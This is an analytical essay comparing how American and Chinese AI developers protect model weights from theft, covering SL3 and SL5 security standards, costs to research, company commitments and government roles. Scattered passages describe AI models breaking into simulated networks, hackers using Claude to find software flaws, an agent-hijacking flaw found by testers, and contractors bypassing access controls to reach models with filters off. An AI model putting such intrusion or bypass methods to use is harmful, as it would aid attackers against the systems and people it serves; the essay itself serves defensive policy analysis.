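A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, so a chip shortage makes theft nearly pointless for commercial purposes. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model because it lacks the hardware and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices.

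For other purposes, a shortage makes theft more attractive. According to RAND's 2023 interim report on weight security, as summarised in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. That saving is worth most to a country that struggles to train such a model itself.

A rough calculation shows how much the purpose matters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and running the model takes about two per weight for each token it processes. Consider a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, with invented figures for its use:

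| Use of the stolen model | Tokens processed | Computing needed, compared with the training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret work by a government agency | 1 trillion a year | About 1% a year |
| A large public service | 1 trillion a day | About four times as much a year |

The agency saves nearly all the computing power the model would have required. The public service also skips the training run, but within three months, running the model uses as much computing power as training it would have. The calculation leaves out the experiments that precede a training run. Mahmood says these use the vast majority of computing power at many frontier developers, so the saving could be much larger.

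Chinese developers could partly get around a shortage of chips. The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which they would use a stolen American model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. No American company could monitor their queries or close their accounts.

Recent events make that more relevant. On 19 November a new American rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI's next flagship model is late, and one of the sources partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes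 increasingly sophisticated distillation as a way to offset the chip controls.

If distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips, and American companies are getting better at stopping it, then stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. This is an inference from incentives, and none of these reports describes a Chinese company turning to theft. The shortage is also only partial. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced AI chips and uses others through foreign cloud services, although the November rule aims to end that cloud access.

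Banerjee guesses that another country might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts that they are worth it when free models are only a few months behind. RAND's most demanding class of attack costs up to $1 billion. Nobody would spend $1 billion to steal weights and resell them for $100 million, but a government might spend that much if it expected a military advantage.

### What would the United States be looking for?

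American officials worry that China will use powerful AI for surveillance, hacking and military decisions, and according to Axios, much of the debate is about the risk of a surprise. An American spy would therefore want to know what Chinese developers have not released and how the Chinese military uses their models.

Test results, plans and contracts might answer those questions better than a weights file would. So might records of who uses a model and how. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, complains that Chinese AI companies, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal misuse of their products. Lee cites a Taiwanese security firm, TeamT5, which found that state-affiliated Chinese hackers more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open-source models. But hackers can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Even full access to DeepSeek's servers would not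 reveal what those hackers were doing, so American intelligence would have to break into their systems instead.

Sabotage is another possible motive, and it does not depend on who has the better model. A saboteur needs to alter a model or its training data, not copy the weights. The lone researcher who tampered with DeepSeek's R1 did so from outside, and an intelligence service might tamper far more carefully with a model meant for the Chinese armed forces. China has the same reason to tamper with American models, especially now that American developers work with the military. This motive seems roughly equal on both sides, and there seems to be no public case of either government acting on it.

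### Promises not to steal for companies

The United States officially distinguishes between spying for national security and spying for business. In January 2014 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which barred intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage but allowed them to do so to protect national security. President Biden repeated the rule in an executive order in October 2022.

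In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping announced a similar understanding. Each said his government would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for competitive advantage, or knowingly support others who did. Lohn recalls the optimism of the time and says there is much less of it now. FireEye, an American security firm, found in 2016 that China-based groups were breaking into fewer networks, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that allegedly continued into that year.

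The American promise also has a weakness, because it restricts why an agency may steal but not from whom. The NSA's reported intrusion into Huawei could comply with it if the agency wanted the source code for surveillance. An agency could likewise take the weights of an unreleased Alibaba model to assess a military threat, and would break the promise only if it did so to help an American competitor. This restriction is hard to enforce for AI, because the companies that would benefit commercially also supply models to the American government, and an analyst who has read a rival's training methods cannot easily forget them when advising a contractor.

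If American agencies keep to the rule, a Chinese developer can lose its secrets to them without facing a new competitor that uses them, but a Chinese agency that stole an American developer's weights might well share them with Chinese companies. Theft by a foreign state would therefore tend to do more commercial harm to the American developer, even if the chance of theft were the same for both.

### Who is better placed to attack?

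China's hacking operations are enormous. Lee reports that Taiwan's government networks faced an average of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025. Such counts include a lot of crude automated probing, so they are a poor measure of skill. Better evidence comes from a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. Its employer's clients included China's state security ministry and armed forces. The group operated from 2018 until June 2026, and its intrusions reached laboratories of the US Department of Energy.

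Chinese intelligence also has far more potential insiders to approach than American intelligence is likely to find inside Chinese companies. About 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China, according to 2022 data that Mahmood cites, and Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. This doesn't show that any particular researcher is disloyal, and many have good reasons to resent pressure to cooperate.

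The United States has long had highly capable hackers. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, placed it alone in the top tier of cyber powers and China in the second. The United States now also has the better AI tools. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. No model could do anything like this a year earlier. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real AI company should be harder to rob, and the thief would still have to get terabytes of weights out unnoticed.

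Chen's warning about Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests that Chinese security officials take the threat seriously. Martin reports that Chen thought some countries could now quickly find software flaws and link them into complete attacks on China's infrastructure. Chen did not discuss China's own hacking. The article criticizes American export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", so it partly promotes China's open models as the alternative.

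America's lead in AI tools helps Chinese hackers as well as American spies. In September Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Chinese hackers can use the best American models until they are caught, then switch to Chinese ones. American developers can reserve their strongest models for trusted users, but those models then become the ones most worth stealing.

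## How well do developers in each country guard their weights, and at what cost?

No frontier developer in either country has shown that it could stop a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service. Recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Reaching SL5, the level meant to stop leading intelligence services, would be expensive and slow their research a lot, and they have accepted only a small part of that expense and delay so far. Much less is public about security at DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers. Their known lapses are serious, but nobody has shown that Chinese weights are easier to steal than American ones.

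### What SL5 would demand

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed plan for reaching SL5. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that took advice from security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, starting around 2028 or 2029.

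At SL5, a developer does its research on a network with no connection to the internet. Researchers may work at several sites, but each link between sites needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a hidden flaw. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks inside the larger one. Customers can't reach this network, so a company could not sell access to a model on it. Thiergart and colleagues expect this restriction to matter less once a model is worth more for in-house research than as a product. Until then, a developer that depends on subscriptions and API fees could isolate only the models it doesn't sell.

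A hardware limit on outgoing data is the last defence against a thief who gets past all the others. It works because weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. To make the theft of a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) take at least a year, a developer could let no more than about 4.3 gigabytes a day out of the enclave. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about a billion tokens a day, or a million for each of a thousand researchers, which should be enough for many kinds of work. But a public service that produced 100 billion tokens a day would send out as much data as the whole model every four days, so any limit that allowed this traffic would be too loose to be useful.

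The same limit restricts training. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. A training run spread over several data centres exchanges huge amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training "may prove infeasible". They speculate that some reinforcement learning could work with one delivery of drives a day. The limit may well be the most expensive requirement in the draft, because developers would have to build larger single sites or accept smaller training runs.

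Inside an enclave, only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers and AI agents can try out unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. This helps people who only need a model's answers, but it does much less for interpretability researchers, who need direct access to the weights to study what happens inside a model.

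Incoming data must wait in a separate staging area while software checks it for poisoned examples and people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that detecting poisoned examples reliably is an unsolved research problem. A developer would therefore face the delay without getting dependable protection.

The main burden of getting more secure chips is delay, because buyers have to ask for better features before the manufacturer finishes the design, years ahead of delivery. SL5 calls for AI chips that keep weights secret even when an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because part of their protection depends on the main processor, and manufacturers don't claim that commercial chips resist physical attack. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this sort of hardware protection fourth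 in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, but neither made their top six for cost-effectiveness.

The rooms would be unpleasant to work in, with no wireless devices, no video calls and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Only staff with the highest internal clearance could enter without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Staffing a room this way around the clock would take more than eight full-time employees, before allowing for holidays. Their salaries would be a trivial expense for a frontier developer, but it would be harder to find engineers who can pass the vetting and are willing to work under these conditions.

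### Why research slows down

Security slows research mostly by restricting access, because wide access makes weights easy to steal. Each additional person or AI agent with access to the newest model, and each additional kind of experiment run on it, gives a thief another way to steal it. Safety researchers may be slowed more than most, since much of their work involves testing how the strongest available model behaves.

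Some of the delay comes from researchers needing approval to run certain experiments or install a tool, and again to regain access when an automatic alarm wrongly locks them out. Other experiments never happen because their results would reveal too much about the weights outside the enclave. Teams also see less of each other's work, so they miss useful results and have fewer colleagues to try ideas on. If a company doesn't trust its newest model, it may stop staff from using it as an assistant, a loss that grows as models improve.

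How much an approval costs depends on how long the experiment takes. If a researcher runs one experiment at a time and can do nothing useful while waiting, then

**Share of output lost = wait / (wait + length of experiment)**

| Length of experiment | Wait for approval | Output lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours | 4 hours | 9% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 33% |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 80% |

These figures are invented, and real researchers run several experiments at once, so they would lose less. But AI agents are making experiments shorter, so any fixed delay slows research proportionally more. A laboratory run largely by agents could not have a person approve every step, which is presumably why the SL5 draft lets agents run experiments in confined environments without a full human review.

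Nobody seems to have published a well-founded estimate of the total money spent or research lost in protecting weights. In *Security*, a talk on 30 May 2025, Thiergart said that dividing up information as strictly as American secret programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and doubted that top engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. In ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), Israeli journalists wrote that tighter security could cost OpenAI and Anthropic a great deal. These judgements are reasonable, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a 5% slowdown from a 50% one.

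Anthropic may have a better idea of how much productivity is lost to security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, it reported in October 2026 that it had built prototype environments with extreme security and run its own workloads in them to measure the loss. It gave no figure. In May, Anthropic had said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

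Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured one narrow cost, the slowdown from using the confidential-computing mode of Nvidia's older H100 chip. It was less than 7% for typical language-model queries and almost nothing for larger models. Their test did not cover training on thousands of chips, where encrypting the traffic between chips might cause a much larger slowdown. Still, the results suggest that the main expense will come from how people work rather than from encryption.

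AI could also make some security work cheaper. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared it with the outside testers it had been paying. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Looking for weaknesses in a network is similar work, although preventing weight theft is a different problem from filtering. Attackers also have access to much the same tools.

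### What American developers have promised

All five leading American developers have published some security commitment. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights. Some of the commitments are much clearer than others about who the attacker is. Some of the texts below date from 2025, and companies revise them often.

| Developer | Document | Commitment on protecting weights |
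| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Maintain or improve its existing protections, which it says are meant for "most attackers"; SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A "High" security standard that names no class of attacker; a stricter "Critical" standard to follow |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with SL4 for models that can largely automate AI research |
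| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | For the most dangerous models, access for a few experts and protection against theft as far as is technically and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state |

None of these is an unconditional promise to stop a leading state from stealing weights. Google DeepMind calls its security levels recommendations and says that following them may depend on whether other developers do the same. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

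Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that once AI can automate AI research, or help a well-funded team design new biological weapons, developers should probably have security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone. In an unusual exception, members of a credible, enforced safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, which could make the goal cheaper. If China joined such a regime, American developers could in principle limit their defenses to weaker attackers, though probably few security chiefs would rely on this.

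### Where American developers stand

In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. Companies don't announce their levels, so this was a personal estimate.

The Financial Times reported newer assessments on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both companies below SL3, as did Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices. If these estimates and Thiergart's are both about right, the two companies have improved by less than one level in 18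 months.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This weakens the assessments, since much of SL3 concerns who can reach the weights from inside. But the finding fits fairly well with an August risk report in which Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a developer that excludes sophisticated ones has arguably not reached it. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer had good enough security against such attackers.

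Anthropic's timetable is tight too. The company thinks it plausible that its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to complete a "strong majority" of its planned security improvements by 1 July 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* similarly forecasts that, on the present path, the industry will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

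Anthropic's known lapses in 2026 were mostly basic ones:

- In late March, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open through a public web address. They included a draft announcement.
- The same month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code tool, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts.
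- In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models they weren't supposed to, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the route had been open for several weeks, and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out.

Nobody took weights in the contractor incident, and there is no sign that anyone did in the other two. But none of the three required a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic discloses more than most companies, so the list doesn't show that it is less secure than OpenAI or xAI.

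### What have they paid for already?

The visible spending so far is on offices, security staff and experiments. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports, drawing on the Financial Times, that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces" and has hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for insider threats. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit.

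| Area | Already paid for | Promised | Only recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | OpenAI's closed-off areas; Meta's separate building | Stronger physical security at Anthropic's data centres, by July 2027 | Shielded rooms with two cleared people always present |
| Networks | Anthropic's prototype isolated environments | Some Anthropic models running in isolation, with no firm date | All SL5 research cut off from the internet, with capped outgoing data |
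| Monitoring | Cryptographic signing of Anthropic's internal token traffic | Central records of all its critical development work, by January 2027 | Constant monitoring of everyone with access to weights |
| Chips | Ordinary commercial security features | No firm date from any developer | Custom features that resist physical attack |

The items in the right-hand column are by far the most expensive, but American developers haven't incurred the cost of SL5, so it isn't a current burden on them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, went further and said that the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match their own warnings about risk. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should make them.

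Security work already competes with other work inside Anthropic. In May 2026 the company postponed the deadline for its isolated-network prototype from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on more ordinary improvements, which it thought would do more good in the short term. That was probably the right decision, because the company had recently left thousands of files publicly accessible, but it shows that even a rich developer can run short of security engineers.

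### What is known about Chinese developers?

Chinese developers publish much less comparable information about how they protect their weights. Most American developers describe these protections in frontier safety policies. By December 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found 12 companies that had published such policies, none of them Chinese.

Z.AI has made one relevant promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed under its former name, Zhipu AI, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. All five American developers in the table of commitments signed too. The signatories agreed to protect their unreleased weights by investing in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, but they did not agree on a level of security or a way to check compliance. That December, DeepSeek and Alibaba joined 15 other Chinese companies in a separate set of safety commitments,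 which are also very general.

The independent ratings are of limited use here. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind overall grades between C and C+. It graded the Chinese developers Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the D range, along with the American developers xAI and Meta. The grades cover safety practices in general and depend partly on what a company publishes, so a secretive developer with excellent security would still score badly. The RAND-based assessments in the Financial Times cover only OpenAI and Anthropic.

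The best-known Chinese lapse came in January 2025, when researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database on the open internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats, and any visitor could take full control of it. Wiz found it within minutes, and DeepSeek closed it quickly once told. This was a failure at the level of SL1 or SL2, and it was worse than Anthropic's exposed files because the keys might have opened other systems. Nobody reported that weights were accessible, and DeepSeek had just published its main model's weights.

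ByteDance's known lapse involved an intern, whom it dismissed in 2024 for interfering with a model's training and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company denied rumours of far larger losses. The intern evidently had enough access to do damage. Someone who can sabotage a training run can't necessarily copy the weights, but strict control over who can change what would help prevent both sabotage and theft. ByteDance also has more reason to worry about theft than Moonshot, since it keeps its strongest models closed.

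These cases are too few to assign the Chinese developers a security level. They suggest that DeepSeek's basic security was poor in early 2025, when it was a small company that had suddenly become famous. They are weak evidence about DeepSeek now, or about Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and presumably has many more security engineers. They also don't show what these companies spend on security.

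If a Chinese developer tried to reach SL5, its burden would differ in some ways from an American company's. Cutting a model off from customers would matter less to a company that earns little from selling access. Any loss of computing efficiency would hurt more, because chips are scarcer in China. Trusted chips would also be harder to obtain. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having, and a Chinese developer could not realistically ask Nvidia to design a chip that would keep out the NSA. Huawei is the obvious alternative. Ascend-CC, one of two promising designs that Thiergart and colleagues mention for keeping weights secret from the host computer, was built for Huawei's Ascend chips, but it is a research design, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

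### Weights in other people's data centres

Developers in both countries rent computing power, so they have to trust the data centre's owner. The owner controls physical access to the machines, and can let in a technician or obey an order from the local government. Encryption on the chip gives some protection against a dishonest administrator, but commercial chips come with no guarantee against physical attack, which the owner is well placed to carry out.

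Chinese developers have had a particular reason to take this risk abroad, because they could use advanced American chips there. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and planned to train a model and bring it back to China. The SL5 draft recommends carrying data on drives, but not training on someone else's servers in a third country.

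A developer that uses rented servers remains partly exposed even if it publishes the finished model. Until release, the server owner's machines hold the unpublished model, along with training code and data that the developer may never publish. An American intelligence service would probably find it easier to gain access to a rented server in Southeast Asia than one in Beijing.

American developers mostly rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other American companies, which would lose a great deal of business if they were caught stealing from customers. American developers are also expanding abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the Emirati company G42 as a partner. The security of weights kept there would depend partly on the honesty of people outside the reach of American police, but OpenAI has more choice about which models to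 send abroad than a Chinese company that can't get enough chips at home.

The American rule of 19 November changes this trade-off, because it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If the United States refuses a licence, a Chinese developer may have to bring its training home. The developer is then less exposed, because a foreign data centre owner no longer holds its unreleased weights, but it has less computing power. That loss results from export controls and shouldn't be counted as part of the security burden, even though it will affect the developer's researchers much as security measures do.

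If the United States grants a licence, the application would presumably reveal which Chinese customer uses which site, and a spy could use that information. Some developers may instead try to rent through intermediaries that hide the customer's identity. Their weights would then be held by companies that are already willing to break American rules and might have few scruples about copying a customer's files.

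## How much of the protection does each government supply?

Neither government appears to supply much of the day-to-day security at its leading AI companies. China orders its developers to protect themselves, screens some of their investors and can demand that they hand over what they hold. The United States offers warnings, testing and some practical help to companies that want it, but requires little by law. There is little public evidence that the Chinese state pays for security at private AI developers, so the idea that they get it free is mostly a guess.

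A government can protect a developer, order it to protect itself, or demand access to its weights. Protection, such as help with vetting staff, lowers the developer's burden. Orders usually raise it, though they may also make theft less likely. Access can increase the risk of theft, because a thief could also target any official who has a copy of the weights.

| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
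| Protection | Counter-espionage guidance, investor screening and public warnings | Threat intelligence, free testing and prosecutions; wider partnerships for willing companies |
| Orders | Graded cybersecurity duties, data-security rules and secrecy rules | State laws on published security plans; no general federal standard for guarding weights |
| Access | A broad legal duty to help intelligence agencies | Early access to new models, voluntary on paper; warrants and other legal orders |

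### What Chinese law requires

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to protect their networks according to a five-grade system. The grade depends on how much damage a successful attack could do. Grade 1 is for systems whose failure would harm only particular people or companies. Grade 3 is for systems whose failure could seriously harm public order or do some harm to national security, and grade 5 is for those whose failure could do exceptionally serious harm to national security. Companies propose their own grade and register with the police from grade 2 upwards. At grade 3, they must have a licensed tester assess the system every year.

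A grade 3 certificate doesn't show that a developer has reached RAND's security level 3 (SL3), because the Chinese grades are based on the harm that could result if a system fails, while RAND's levels are based on the attacker it should stop. The developer also pays for the work, and since January 2026 the most serious breaches can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data so broadly that model weights plainly qualify. Its stricter duties apply to "important data", which officials identify through regional and industry catalogues. A company that handles such data must name a responsible officer, assess its risks regularly and follow special rules before sending the data abroad. It is unclear whether an ordinary commercial model's weights would count as important data, though some of its training data might.

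China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, allows officials to classify scientific and technical information. Companies must keep classified material on approved systems, separate from the internet, and control which staff can see it. A model built for the armed forces could become a state secret, though a chatbot does not become one just because it is valuable. The military model's developer would then need something like the isolated network in the SL5 draft, at least for that model.

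The clearest legal basis for direct state help is China's 2021 counter-espionage rules. State security agencies draw up lists of organisations that foreign spies are likely to target. Those organisations must train their staff and take protective measures, while the agencies give guidance and inspect the results. DeepSeek and Alibaba are obvious candidates, but the lists aren't public. Even a company on the lists would have to do most of the work itself.

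China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is mainly about the state's access to information. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and Article 14 lets agencies ask them for help. Chinese officials point out that the law also requires agencies to respect people's rights, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty to help extends. In practice, a Chinese developer would have little chance of defeating a demand from the Ministry of State Security in court.

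A separate rule from 2021 requires software companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and the ministry shares the reports with a centre run by the police. This can help defenders respond quickly, but officials may also learn how to break into a product before its maker has fixed it.

Chinese regulators enforce their rules on AI companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026) records an inquiry that the internet regulator announced in April. On 6 July the regulator published its first results, which involved Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax. The inquiry covered harmful content as well as data security. Chinese officials often use "AI security" for both, so a tough campaign under that name may do little to prevent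 weight theft.

### Investors, exports and foreign suppliers

In the best-known case of the Chinese state protecting a private AI developer, officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, began screening potential investors in early 2025 before they could meet the company's managers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* links the screening to fears of data leaks and unauthorised acquisitions. It also reports limits on some employees' travel, but leaves open whether the company or the authorities imposed them.

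The screening provides some security, because a spy could pose as an investor and ask to see technical plans before putting in money. It also saved DeepSeek the work of checking visitors, though the company probably needed little outside money anyway, since it had about 130 employees and a hedge fund as its parent. The same screening would be a much greater burden on a start-up that was running out of cash.

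The Chinese government can also block a sale. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Beijing had made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. This kept an American company from acquiring the technology, but the owners lost their buyer. The United States also reviews foreign purchases of its companies, through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or APIs. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.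 Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls guard against lawful transfers, since thieves would ignore licensing rules. They might stop a developer from selling a sensitive model to a foreign company, or from putting its weights in a foreign data centre where someone could steal them. The developer would bear the paperwork, delay and lost business. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed American models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

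Chinese government pressure to replace foreign suppliers also both helps and burdens developers. It extends beyond the chips Lohn described. In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. Replacing that software would remove one route for foreign spies, but it takes engineers' time, and the replacement may be worse at catching intruders. Chinese suppliers also have to cooperate with Chinese intelligence, so the change could make it easier for the government to access a developer's systems.

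The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These subsidies reduce the cost of computing but don't pay for guards, isolated networks or background checks. There are no comparable public figures for state spending on such protection at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The state may provide some in secret, because security services rarely disclose what they do for a company.

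### The relay warning and the September inquiry

China's Ministry of State Security has given developers one modest form of help by warning them about relay services, which connect Chinese developers to American models. Jiang reports that the ministry posted the warning on its WeChat account on 8 June 2026. It acknowledged that relays were convenient and cheap, but warned that some stored users' data without adequate encryption. It advised developers to use authorised platforms and take precautions with users' data.

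This advice was sensible and cost the developers nothing, but it was only advice, and it concerned the data they send out rather than their model weights.

Three months later the same concern led to a reported investigation. On 10 September Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese companies of relaying customers' requests to Claude to collect its answers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million of them and Moonshot for about 23 million, both between May and July. DeepSeek made more than 12.1 million in 14 days in July. In one ten-day period Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

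On 22 September The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was investigating two of the seven companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It cited people with knowledge of the matter. The regulator had summoned all seven and questioned staff at those two, but had not decided on any penalty. Neither company had commented publicly. ynet reported that some of the forwarded requests contained information connected with military sites, and that the authorities were checking whether anyone had broken the law on sending data abroad.

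The inquiry is plausible but unconfirmed. Other outlets repeated the story, but they apparently relied on The Information, so their reports add little support. The ministry's June warning makes the inquiry more believable, since Chinese officials were already worried about this kind of leak. An inquiry would not prove Anthropic's claim that real users' requests reached Claude.

If the report is right, the regulator focused on the companies in Anthropic's examples of forwarded user data rather than on Alibaba, which had by far the most exchanges. That suggests it cared more about Chinese information reaching an American company than about the copying of American models. The state was protecting its own secrets and the companies' users, not the companies themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have saved on training by using Claude, but they now face the cost of an investigation.

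### What American agencies offer

American developers can get help from several federal agencies, and much of it is free:

| Agency | Help it can give a developer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Intelligence about foreign hackers, and guidance on securing AI systems | Secrecy limits what it can share |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warnings about software flaws, and help after an attack | Staff losses |
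| FBI | Warnings to victims, and criminal investigations | Often arrives after the theft |
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary testing of models and products | Mostly tests the AI, not the building or network around the weights |

CAISI's testing can be valuable. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testing was security work that OpenAI did not have to buy, but it protected customers rather than model weights.

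The NSA also has a well-developed, free service for military contractors that blocks connections to known malicious sites, scans internet-facing systems and shares intelligence. A company with a Pentagon contract can qualify. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its June security memorandum mentions agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on classified networks, so several frontier developers can presumably use the service already.

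The memorandum itself, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), goes further. President Trump signed it on 5 June and gave officials until 3 October to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence, attacking companies' defences in joint exercises, vetting staff, securing data centres and doing research that companies can't undertake alone. Staff vetting could be especially useful because a private company can't search classified records for a job applicant's links to a foreign spy agency.

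Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) lists the FBI among the agencies that should build close relationships with AI companies. But the memorandum itself assigns the security partnerships to the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA. It makes the programme subject to available funds and sets no minimum level of service, so a developer could get a great deal from it or very little.

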